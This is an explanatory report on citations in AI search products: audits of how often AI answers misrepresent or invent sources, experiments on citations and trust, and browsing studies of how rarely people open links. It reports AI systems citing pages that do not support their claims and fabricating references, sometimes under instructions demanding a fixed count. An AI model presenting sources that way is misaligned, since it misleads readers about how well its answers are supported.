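A page can support a claim and still be a poor source for it. Seo and colleagues gave ten models with search 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask for expert help with subjects such as medicine, law and programming. Another model then judged 761,495 of the resulting citations. In 30.6 percent of them, the answer misrepresented the page. In 27.1 percent, the page was an unsuitable type of source for the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. The researchers call these failures "verified misguidance" because the page is real and the link makes the answer look verified.

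Models that chose suitable types of sources more often also tended to misrepresent the cited pages more often. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable type of source for 8.0 percent of its citations and misrepresented the page in 42.3 percent. Anthropic's Claude Haiku chose an unsuitable type for 30.1 percent and misrepresented the page in 12.3 percent. Models from the same company had similar results, which suggests that the search system behind a model largely determines the kind of page it cites.

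In one example, all ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs. Someone who read only the answers couldn't have told which had the better source.

The suitability score depends only on the subject and the type of page, so a careful blog post by a specialist could fail and a badly written official page could pass. The 27.1 percent is better read as a measure of how often models cite sources that need extra scrutiny than as a count of bad pages.

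### References that don't exist

Models can also invent references. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, asked 13 models for lists of publications in 40 areas of computer science. The share of references that the researchers couldn't match to a real publication ranged from 14 percent for DeepSeek to 95 percent for Tencent's Hunyuan, and was 51 percent for GPT-5. References with recent dates were more likely to be invalid. About 28 percent of those dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99 percent of those dated 2025, a year the models' training data could have covered only in part.

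The instructions required an exact number of references and did not allow an empty list, so a model that ran out of real papers could comply only by making some up. This is an extreme version of the incentive to guess that Kalai and his colleagues described. Someone who asks for one well-known paper should see far fewer made-up references.

The pattern suggests that the models were citing from memory, but switching on search barely changed the average rate, which was 53 percent without search and 55 percent with it. The researchers controlled search through a third-party service, so the results may not reflect how the companies' own products search.

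Invented links were much rarer in tests of answers written with search. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted a link as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this test, 3 to 13 percent of links from ten systems had probably never existed. The rate was 10.7 percent for "deep research" agents, which run many searches to write a long report, and 4.8 percent for ordinary models with search. Amani and colleagues used the same categories with newer models and found rates of only 1 to 2 percent. Citing web pages and citing scholarly work are different tasks, but the size of the gap fits the view that models invent sources mostly when they cite from memory.

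Invented links are also the easiest citation failure to fix, because software can test whether a page opens. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool to check links, the share confirmed as broken fell below 1 percent. But a page that opens may not support the claim it is cited for. In *OpenBioRQ*, nearly all the cited papers existed, but only 37 percent of the citations fully supported the claim, and another 47 percent supported part of it.

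### Did the answer come from the cited page?

A model may cite a page that supports a claim without having taken the claim from that page, so Wallat and colleagues treat faithfulness separately from correctness. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes a study by van Dort and Heuss (2026) of the inner workings of a retrieval-augmented model. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

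Outside researchers can't examine Google's model in this way, so the evidence on AI Overviews is indirect. Agnoli and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between how well the cited pages supported an Overview and its score for accuracy and completeness. One might expect a correlation if Overviews drew their answers from those pages. Overviews with no links earned 40.4 percent of the available points, about the same as the 39.2 percent for those with links. The researchers suggest that Gemini may write health answers largely from its training data and find pages to match, or that the pages themselves may be out of date or not reflect medical consensus.

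The scoring could also hide a link between citation support and accuracy. Overviews lost most of its accuracy points for omissions, which can't be found by checking the claims in an answer. Amani and colleagues compared individual claims instead, and found that supported claims were more accurate. ChatGPT's claims scored 3.47 out of 5 for factuality when the adjacent citation supported them, and 2.84 when no source it had retrieved supported them. The lack of a supporting source is therefore some reason to doubt a claim, but good sourcing doesn't mean that a health answer is complete.

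### What the links are good for

AI Overviews link to fairly credible websites. Xu and colleagues used a credibility scale from 0 to 1 on which Reuters scores 1 and Facebook about 0.4. The sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all results on the same first page. About half of the first-page results came from social media and similar platforms, compared with 14 percent of the Overviews' links.

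This advantage depends on how far down the page people would otherwise have looked. The first ordinary result had an average credibility score of 0.78, slightly higher than the Overviews' links for the same searches, and the first five results scored almost the same as those links.

Other audits are less favourable to Google. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited government and educational sites less often than ordinary results. On questions about politicians, 11.4 percent of the rated sources in the Overviews had questionable credibility, compared with 10.6 percent in ordinary results. On health topics, Agnoli and colleagues found that the pages Overviews cited scored lower than the top five results on four of six quality criteria, although the differences were small. The Overviews cited more commercial publishers, such as WebMD, and fewer academic health systems and government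 agencies.

The clearest benefit of citations is that they help readers find errors. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues asked Google who had won, and the AI Overview named Paul. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said he had won. Anyone who opened the links could have traced the mistake to that post. A chat-only product that made the same mistake would have given them no links to check.

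## Do citations make people trust wrong answers?

Google's false answer about the Jake Paul fight came with several sources, which may have made it more convincing to readers who didn't open them. Experiments suggest that links make people trust an answer slightly more, and that bad links can raise trust about as much as good ones. But people can trust an answer more without relying on it more. When researchers tested whether people accepted wrong answers, people accepted fewer of them when links to relevant pages were added.

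### Valid links, random links and no links

A citation might raise trust even if nobody opens it. It offers a way to check the answer, and it suggests that somebody else stands behind the claim, which psychologists call social proof. Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested this in March 2024 with 303 people recruited online (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). Each person asked a chatbot ten questions on any subject. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers' software cut them to three sentences. Each participant saw either no citations, one per answer or five per answer. The citations were either "valid" or random. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

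ChatGPT wrote its answers without using either kind of citation. To find the valid citations, software searched Google for the text of the finished answer and attached the top results, much as Gemini's "double-check" button did. A valid citation therefore led to a page on the right subject, but that page didn't necessarily support the answer. The random citations came from searches for earlier participants' questions.

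Average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than those with valid ones, and only 0.13 points higher than those with none. The researchers conclude that even random citations raise trust, but by a rough calculation from the group sizes, chance alone could easily produce a gain that small.

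The gap in trust between answers with valid and random citations is also puzzling, because the two kinds of citation looked identical most of the time. Each appeared as a number in brackets, and participants saw its web address only if they moved the mouse over it, which they did for about one answer in ten. For these checked answers to cause the whole gap, their ratings would have had to drop by almost three points. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, less than a point below the average for all answers with citations. Much of the gap may therefore come from chance differences between the people in the two groups. A simpler reading is that a number in brackets raised trust by 0.3 or 0.4 points, whether the citation was valid or random.

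Even this estimate is less certain than it looks, because the analysis treats the 3,040 ratings as independent. They came from about 300 people, some of whom presumably rated everything highly.

Ding and colleagues also didn't check whether the answers were right. Because they assigned citations at random, each group should have received a similar share of wrong answers, so citations raised trust without a matching rise in accuracy. But the experiment can't show whether trust rose as much for the wrong answers as for the right ones.

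### One set of Google answers, six presentations

Li and Aral tested links on a much larger sample, along with several other features of AI search. In March and April 2024, 4,927 US adults read answers to nine questions, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime and how often adults need vaccines. The researchers had copied the answers from Google's AI search feature, later renamed AI Overviews. Everyone read the same text, but each of six groups of about 800 people saw it presented differently.

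Participants rated how much they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The researchers reversed the bias rating and averaged the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. The table compares each group's trust score with that of the group that saw a plain AI answer.

| Group | What people saw | Difference in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answer | The text without links, described as AI-generated | – |
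| Traditional search | The text laid out as an ordinary Google result and described as not AI-generated | +0.04 |
| Links | The AI answer with clickable links, some of them bad | +0.09 |
| Explanation | The AI answer, after a text based on Google's account of how the feature works | −0.01 |
| Uncertainty colours | The AI answer with green marking statements that web content supported and orange marking doubtful ones, or with orange only | −0.16 |
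| User ratings | The AI answer with an invented percentage of users who found it helpful | +0.02 |

Links had a small effect, about 1.5 percent of the scale's full range. They also made people slightly more willing to share the answer with a friend. Averaging all the user ratings together understates their effect, because some of the invented percentages were high and others low. Answers that supposedly pleased 5 to 35 percent of users scored 0.21 points lower than answers that supposedly pleased 65 to 95 percent, a difference more than twice the effect of links.

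To test bad links, Li and Aral made second versions of seven answers, replacing one link in each. The new link was broken in five versions and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each person in the links group saw three of these versions among the nine answers. Trust in the altered answers was 0.02 points lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Since each altered answer had only one bad link, the result doesn't show how people would react if every link were bad.

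The researchers left two answers out of this comparison because Google had already made mistakes in them. One answer, about how governments fight inflation, included higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Links significantly raised trust in this answer, so it is the study's clearest case of links making people trust a wrong answer more. The other answer said that a booster vaccine every ten years was recommended for people aged 19 to 26, while the cited article gave a much wider age range. Links didn't significantly raise trust in that answer.

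Links had a significant effect for only three of the nine topics: inflation, jobs replaced by AI, and civilian oversight of the police. For gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines and climate change, the effect could have been chance. Each topic supplied only a ninth of the ratings, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. But a separate test found that the effect of links varied by topic, so the average shouldn't be applied to every kind of question.

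Li and Aral also ran a check that accounts for each person giving several ratings. They randomly reshuffled the group assignments 500 times and counted how often a difference as large as the real one appeared by chance. This happened in 3 percent of the reshuffles for the effect of links, and in 27 percent for the difference between AI-labelled text and traditional search. The effect of links therefore passed the check, but the finding that people trust text less when it carries an AI label did not. The finding that people are less willing to share AI-labelled text also passed.

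The explanation group provides a rare test of how a company frames its own product. Participants read that Google's system reduces hallucination by backing its output with high-quality web results, and that it has drawbacks such as misinterpretation and bias. On average, the explanation changed neither trust nor willingness to share. It raised both among people who had never used generative AI, who had the least experience to judge it by. This is one of many subgroup results in the study, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

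### Answers about politics

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment trusted answers to political questions about 0.3 points more than other answers. The researchers suspect that participants framed those questions to fit what they already believed. If so, citations might matter most when an answer goes against the reader's beliefs, because the reader then needs more convincing.

*The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) tested this idea and found no support for it. The researchers told versions of ChatGPT to answer as a Democrat, an independent or a Republican, and to include either three citations or none. The questions covered six divisive topics, including abortion, gun laws and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Participants rated screenshots of the answers on a seven-point scale, and the main analysis covered the 66 who called themselves liberal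 or conservative.

Citations made no significant difference to how people rated the chatbot, whether its answer confirmed or challenged their politics. The answer's political slant mattered much more. People rated the chatbot's performance 0.55 points higher and its morality 0.97 points higher when the answer confirmed their views than when it challenged them. Ratings for moderate answers were nearly as high as for confirming ones.

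This study had 66 participants who each gave six ratings, which is too few to detect an effect as small as the one Li and Aral found. It does suggest that citations matter much less than political agreement. Participants also couldn't open the citations, which were in a screenshot, so they couldn't discover that a source was better than they expected.

### Do people prefer answers with more links?

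Votes between competing answers show what people reward when they use these products for their own questions. Search Arena, a public website, collects blind votes of this kind on answers from models with web search. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed about 12,000 votes from March to May 2025. They used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from paired contests, and added a term for the features of the answers:

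log [P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = s_A − s_B + βd

Here s_A and s_B are the overall strengths of the two AI models, and d is the difference between their answers on a feature such as the number of citations, put on a common scale. If β is above zero, voters tended to prefer the answer with more of that feature.

Voters preferred answers with more citations (β = 0.21) and longer answers (β = 0.33). The researchers then had a language model check, for about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Voters rewarded irrelevant citations (β = 0.27) almost as much as ones that supported the claim (β = 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect on votes.

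Many of the irrelevant citations would have looked fine at a glance. Some led to loosely related pages, and others accompanied claims that went slightly beyond the page's content. Miroyan and colleagues also stress that these are correlations. An answer with more citations may draw on more research or cover more of the question, and a voter could prefer it for those reasons without noticing the links. Voting for the better of two answers also doesn't mean the voter believed it.

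Expert voters seem less easily swayed by citations. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform where researchers judge answers to scientific questions, voters cared less about the number of citations than Search Arena's did, and they clearly preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these votes, allowing for differences in length and content. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations made an answer 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while a similar increase in the variety of its sources made it 1.8 points more likely.

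They found the same pattern in a small second dataset of 169 comparisons by annotators with PhD-level training. Those annotators also marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. Both groups were judging questions in their own field and could look at the sources. A typical Search Arena voter could also open the links, but probably knew less about what the sources should contain.

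These preferences can affect future products, because developers use such votes to train and rank models. If most voters prefer answers with irrelevant citations, training on their votes will make models more likely to add them. Developers also use language models instead of people to judge answers, but this may not correct the problem. Hou and colleagues tested four such judges, and all of them favoured varied sources more strongly than the human researchers did, although the judges couldn't open any of the sources.

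### When links made people accept fewer wrong answers

None of these studies recorded whether people accepted wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) did, in an earlier experiment with Theta, the fictional model from the study of machines, tools and companions. In a similar set-up, 308 US adults answered eight hard questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, and Theta was right on half of them. Participants saw Theta's answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

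| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

People agreed with Theta's bare answers more often when the answers were wrong, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong on their own. The comparisons between rows are more useful. Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, making them agree more when Theta was right and less when it was wrong.

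Commercial products nearly always explain their answers, so the second and fourth rows are the closest to ordinary use. In those rows, links raised agreement with right answers by about 2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 6. People still agreed with more than three quarters of the wrong answers.

When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised the share of participants who reached the right answer from 22 to 32 percent. But participants also rated Theta's wrong answer as better justified, at 3.9 out of 7 instead of 2.8, and their confidence in their own final answers rose from 4.9 to 5.4. From these ratings alone, researchers could have concluded that links make people more gullible. Some of the extra confidence was warranted because more participants were right, but the study doesn't report confidence separately for those who were wrong.

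This result makes the trust studies harder to interpret. Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral showed that links raise trust ratings, but ratings can rise while people accept fewer wrong answers. The experiments also used links of different quality. Theta's links were all real and relevant, and the pages were mostly accurate, so they often contradicted Theta when it was wrong. In written comments, 45 participants said they had gone against Theta when the linked pages contradicted it. Kim and colleagues expect that broken or worthless links wouldn't help and might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

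Another 29 participants said they had rejected answers because they had no links. This is sensible if a missing link means the product found nothing, but it can also lead people to reject correct answers that a model produces from its training.

Some of Theta's explanations contained signs of an error, even without links. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that Brazil had more than two thirds of South America's population but gave the figures as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Participants agreed with 70 percent of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83 percent of those with consistent ones. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so contradictions were a reliable sign of error, unlike in the later Theta experiment. But the contradictions occurred by accident and in only three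 questions, and something else about those questions might have made people doubt Theta.

### Can the extra trust be deserved?

There is a good case that citations mostly mislead. Products attach them to both right and wrong answers, and audits have found that the cited pages fail to support 11 to 43 percent of the claims in AI Overviews. People who don't open the links can't tell which claims are unsupported. A company could therefore win more trust by adding links without making its answers more accurate, and the Search Arena votes suggest that users would reward it for doing so.

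However, most of these experiments removed a connection between links and accuracy that exists in real products. Li and Aral showed everyone the same text, so the links in their experiment were unrelated to whether it was true. In a chatbot that searches only some of the time, a link usually shows that it ran a search, and search makes answers about recent news and obscure facts much more accurate. It is therefore reasonable to trust a chatbot's account of today's news more when it has links. Links are a weaker signal in AI Overviews because nearly all Overviews have them. In the audit of Google's health answers, Overviews with links scored no better than those without.

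People may also start out trusting the answers too little. If a product is usually right but its users often reject its answers, more trust could help them even if it rises equally for right and wrong answers. Suppose 910 of a product's 1,000 answers are right, the rate Oumi measured for AI Overviews in February 2026. Users accept 80 percent of the answers without links and 90 percent with them, and the links have the same effect on right and wrong answers.

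| | Without links | With links | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 728 | 819 | +91 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 72 | 81 | +9 |

Users accept 91 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones. If G is what a user gains by accepting a right answer and C is what it costs to accept a wrong one, the links do harm only if 9C is greater than 91G, which means that a wrong acceptance must cost about ten times what a right one gains. More generally, for a product that is right a share a of the time, links like these do harm when

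C / G > a / (1 − a)

The size of the rise in acceptance drops out of the formula, so whether links do net harm depends on the product's accuracy and on how the harm from accepting a wrong answer compares with the benefit of accepting a right one. If the product is right 70 percent of the time, links do net harm when that harm is more than 2.3 times the benefit. At 99 percent accuracy, the harm must be more than 99 times the benefit.

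The gain from accepting a right answer is often small, because a user who rejects it can usually look the fact up elsewhere. If accepting it saves two minutes of searching, the links do more harm than good when accepting a wrong answer is, on average, as bad for the user as losing more than about twenty minutes. Getting a river's name wrong in a pub quiz is less harmful than that, while taking the wrong dose of a medicine can be far more harmful. The same links could therefore benefit people who ask trivia questions and harm people who ask about their health, even if the product were equally accurate on both.

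The ten-point rise in this example is invented. Ding and colleagues found small increases in trust ratings, as did Li and Aral, but nobody knows how many more answers people would accept as a result.

Even when links like these do more good than harm, they don't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. In the example, users accept 800 answers without links and 900 with them, and 91 percent of the accepted answers are right in both cases. They would do equally well without links if they were less suspicious of every answer.

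The links in the Theta experiment were more useful. If they had the same effect here, raising acceptance of explained answers by 1.7 points when the answers were right and lowering it by 5.9 points when they were wrong, users would accept about 15 more right answers and 5 fewer wrong ones. That would be an improvement however serious a mistake is, but it depends on the linked pages contradicting the wrong answers. When a product takes its mistake from the page it cites, as Google apparently did with the satirical post about the boxing match, the page contains the same mistake, and the reader has to notice that the page is wrong.

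## Do people check the sources?

Source links help people catch wrong answers only if they open them. In everyday Google searches, people very rarely open the sources an AI Overview cites. They check more in experiments, especially when researchers pay them for answering correctly, but even then they may check the AI's correct answers as often as its wrong ones.

### What browsing records show

In March 2025, 900 US adults let software record the web addresses they visited. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses these records to show what people did after each Google search. In April, the researchers repeated the searches to find out which ones produced an AI Overview, and 18 percent did.

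When a page had an Overview, people clicked on a source cited in it in about 1 percent of visits and on an ordinary result in 8 percent. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits to pages without an Overview. They stopped browsing altogether after 26 percent of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

The 1 percent is an estimate, because the software recorded the addresses of pages people visited, not their clicks. The researchers counted a click when the next page a person visited matched a link on the results page. They had collected only the first three sources in each Overview, and some links had probably changed between March and April, so they will have missed some clicks. They may also have overcounted, because they treated a visit to a page that appeared in both the Overview and the ordinary results as a click on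 the Overview. The true figure could well be 2 percent but is unlikely to be 20 percent.

Some people may also have checked an Overview by opening an ordinary result or searching again, rather than using its links. The records can't show why anyone visited a page.

The gap between click rates of 8 and 15 percent is harder to interpret, because Google shows Overviews more often for some kinds of search than others. They appeared for 8 percent of searches of one or two words and for 60 percent of those that began with a question word. Even without an Overview, someone asking for the date of the next full moon would be less likely to click a link than someone typing "facebook" to reach the website.

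Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed the records, allowing for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits. The odds of a click on a result were still about half as high with an Overview on the page as without one, though the gap was slightly smaller for longer searches. They don't claim that the Overview caused the difference, because the searches could have differed in other ways.

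### An experiment that hid the Overviews

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and hid AI Overviews from a randomly chosen group of them. A browser extension recorded the participants' searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026.

The extension changed nothing for 396 of these people. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. More than 95 percent of people in the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so few of them can have changed their behaviour because they knew what the researchers were testing.

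Agarwal and Sen released a draft in April 2026 and revised it in June. According to PPC Land, the revision covers 68,089 searches by the first two groups, and 41 percent of them triggered an Overview. On those searches, people who saw the Overview made 0.37 clicks per search on unpaid links to other websites, compared with 0.62 for people whose Overview was hidden. No such click occurred in 73 percent of searches with the Overview and 54 percent without it. Using unrounded figures, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that Overviews reduced clicks by 39.8 percent and increased searches without a click by 34.5 percent.

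The table gives clicks per search for different kinds of results page. The first row is from the June revision and the others from the April draft.

| Searches | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All that triggered an Overview | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| No Overview triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The last row is a check on the method. Those pages contained nothing for the extension to hide, and the two groups clicked about equally often.

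Overviews reduced clicks only when they were at the top of the page, where more than 87 percent of them appeared. The links just below them lost the most clicks. In the April draft, the first ordinary result received 0.12 clicks per search under a top-placed Overview and 0.23 when the Overview was hidden. This fits the older finding that students favoured whatever Google put first. But Google chose where each Overview went, and it may place them lower on searches where people want a website anyway. To measure the effect of position, researchers would have to show the same Overview at random positions on the page.

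Many searches end without a click even without an Overview. In the April draft, about half of the searches that triggered no Overview ended that way. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate by the research firm SparkToro that as many as 68 percent of all US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website.

The experiment doesn't measure how many people stopped checking. When the Overview was hidden, people had to open a page to get much of an answer, so most of their extra clicks were probably to get an answer rather than to check one. Still, those readers saw the information on its original page, with its date, author and surrounding text, while readers of an Overview mostly saw only Google's summary.

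Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the Overviews accounted for about 8 percent of all clicks. In Seufert's podcast interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen describes this as higher than Pew's figure of 1 percent, but the two aren't comparable because Pew's is a share of visits. If people clicked on a cited source in 1 percent of visits and on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits, cited sources received about 11 percent of clicks, which roughly agrees with Agarwal and Sen's result.

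### Satisfaction and the quality of clicks

Removing the Overviews made no measurable difference to how people felt about Google. At the end of the study, both groups rated it about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, information quality and how easily they found things. Agarwal told Seufert that people might have forgotten a small gain in convenience by the time they answered the survey. The researchers didn't test whether either group ended up with more correct information, so the quality ratings show only how good people thought the information was.

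Google presents the effect on clicks more favourably. It says in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks to websites have been "relatively stable" from one year to the next, and that "quality clicks", after which the user doesn't quickly return to the results, have risen slightly. It says people may not need to click for a quick fact, such as the date of the next full moon, but do click to explore a subject further. The post gives no figures that outsiders could check.

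Total clicks can stay stable while clicks per search fall, if people search more. But Agarwal and Sen found that people who saw Overviews searched about as often as people who didn't, although two weeks is too short to detect a gradual change in habits.

Their results are harder to reconcile with the claim about quality. If Overviews mainly eliminated pointless visits, the remaining visits should have been better on average. But the two groups were equally likely to press the back button and equally likely to leave within ten seconds without doing anything, and they spent a similar time on the pages they opened. Sen told Seufert that Google might be measuring something the extension couldn't record, such as purchases, or using a much larger sample.

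### Why the AI Mode results are only suggestive

Across all searches, people in the AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for people who used Google as usual. They also rated their satisfaction more than a point lower on the five-point scale.

Many people left this group, however, either by uninstalling the extension or by getting around it with a setting that makes Google show only web links. Those who stayed may have liked AI Mode more than those who left, so the true drop in satisfaction may be larger. They may also have cared less about visiting websites, so AI Mode itself may have reduced clicks by less than the figures suggest.

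Agarwal and Sen also counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, however many questions the person asked. This raises AI Mode's clicks per search, so counting each question separately would widen the gap. Because errors are possible in both directions, the results suggest that people click less in AI Mode but can't show by how much.

### How often people check in experiments

Participants in a study by Ding and colleagues trusted answers slightly more when the answers had citations. The study counted a citation as checked if a participant hovered over it. Participants checked citations for 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8 percent), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. Even those 83 may not have read a source.

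Ouyang and Narechania compared nine chatbots. They asked 12 students to study answers to questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn and judge their accuracy, but didn't mention the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22 percent and a click rate of about 12 percent. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with chatbots whose references were poor. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, and some probably knew enough about autumn leaves to judge that answer unaided. Still, the low hover and click rates are notable because the students had been asked to judge accuracy.

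Checking was much more common in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), where it was easy and correct answers earned money. In the study, 199 people answered six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, but many websites list Asian elephants. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which included working links and was wrong half the time. People could click a button to search Google for the question, or use any other source.

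| Study | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Clicking on a source cited in an AI Overview | 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking on a reference | About 12% for ChatGPT, the highest rate |
| Yazan and colleagues | Visiting any website other than an AI tool | About 55% of questions |

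The 55 percent probably overstates what people do at home. Participants earned £0.10 per question, had a search button in front of them and knew that an extension was recording the pages they visited. Many others had dropped out when they learned about the extension.

Even these participants rarely used the chatbot's own links, which led to only 1 percent of the non-AI pages they visited. They ran their own searches instead. Counting only clicks on citations can therefore miss a lot of checking, and the 1 percent in Pew's data may partly reflect how people prefer to check.

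### Checking didn't end reliance

Participants in this experiment still depended heavily on the chatbot. Their odds of choosing the right answer were nearly eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate.

The choice of questions partly explains this. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which websites disagree and took the wrong options from misleading search results, so a quick search could easily turn up a page that agreed with the chatbot's wrong answer. Many participants said they looked for agreement between sources. Since they had already seen the chatbot's answer, one matching page may have been enough to convince them.

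People who consulted other AI tools got more questions right. But the same person did no better on the questions where they used those tools more. The advantage may therefore come from differences in who chooses to consult other tools, rather than from the answers those tools give.

Whether people checked depended mostly on personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, 54 for some and 63 for none. Yet 115 said they decided case by case. Some of them may have varied their use of AI tools instead, but many seem to have been less selective than they thought.

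People were more likely to visit a website when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Whether the chatbot was wrong had no detectable effect on whether they visited one. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot also often rejected its correct answers.

Half of the participants got a friendlier version of the chatbot, which added emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!" to the same answers. They checked about as often as the others but agreed with the chatbot more when it was wrong. Because the researchers assigned the friendly version at random, this is more direct evidence about friendliness than their earlier survey of ChatGPT and Google users.

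### Why do people who check trust less?

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. The researchers expected this because the philosopher Annette Baier associated trust with a willingness not to monitor. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, doesn't watch the repair. By the same reasoning, users check an answer's sources when they doubt it.

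Checking could also reduce trust. Participants rated each answer after they could look at its citations, and 87 of the 197 had random ones. Someone who asked about the Moon and found a link to a recipe site had good reason to give a lower rating. Or a third factor could affect both checking and trust, such as an odd-sounding answer or a user's general scepticism. The correlation would look much the same in each case. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask a random half of users to open a source before rating the answer.

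Yazan and colleagues similarly found that people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other websites. They describe this as the effect of prior trust, but they measured trust after the task. By then, people who had checked might have trusted chatbots less because they had found several of the chatbot's mistakes.

Agarwal and Sen asked about trust before their experiment began. In the April draft, people who rated their trust in AI information at 4 or 5 out of 5 made about 0.10 fewer clicks per search than everyone else when they saw an Overview. When Overviews were hidden, the gap was 0.02. Later clicks can't have caused the earlier ratings, so this supports the idea that trust comes first. The support is weak because the difference between the two gaps wasn't statistically significant, and people click for many reasons besides checking.

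### When is it reasonable not to check?

Nobody has time to verify every answer, and for most questions it wouldn't be worth it. A check pays off on average when

e × d × L > t

where e is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, L is what the mistake would cost, and t is the cost of checking. Suppose 9 percent of answers are wrong, as in the February 2026 test of AI Overviews, and a one-minute check catches half of the mistakes. The user then finds one mistake in about 22 checks, so checking is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than 22 minutes of trouble. If only 1 percent of answers are wrong, it has to cost more than 200 minutes. Mistakes about trivia rarely cost that much.

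d also varies, and the 50 percent figure is invented. A single official page can settle when a museum opens. But websites contradict each other on the questions Yazan and colleagues chose, so a user may learn very little from a quick look at one page.

A user can also learn something from a link without opening it. Most of the nine chatbots that Ouyang and Narechania studied showed an icon or some text with each reference. Someone who sees the name of a national health service beside a medical answer has more reason to accept the answer than someone who sees the name of a supplement shop. Clicks and hovers don't record that judgment, so the low rates understate how much people use citations. But a familiar name is weak evidence that the page supports the claim, as the audit of trending searches found.

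Chapekis and colleagues note that on a small screen, such as a phone's, an AI Overview may show no sources until the user taps "Show more".

The low rates would be less worrying if people mainly checked the answers that needed it. They may do this in everyday life, since none of the browsing studies recorded whether the answers were right or how much depended on them. But participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues checked wrong answers no more often than right ones, which gives some reason to doubt it. People usually know how serious a mistake would be, so the stakes are a better guide to when to check than whether an answer sounds right.

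## Which products and designs help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

A better product might help people doubt wrong answers more than right ones. To test whether a product does this, researchers have to examine what people conclude from right answers separately from what they conclude from wrong ones.

### Choosing a car

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 Americans to choose vehicles for a delivery business. In each of five tasks, participants had to pick which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine built on Bing. The others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, with hidden instructions that described the model as a search engine. The model apparently answered from its training, so this was a chat-only product presented as a search tool.

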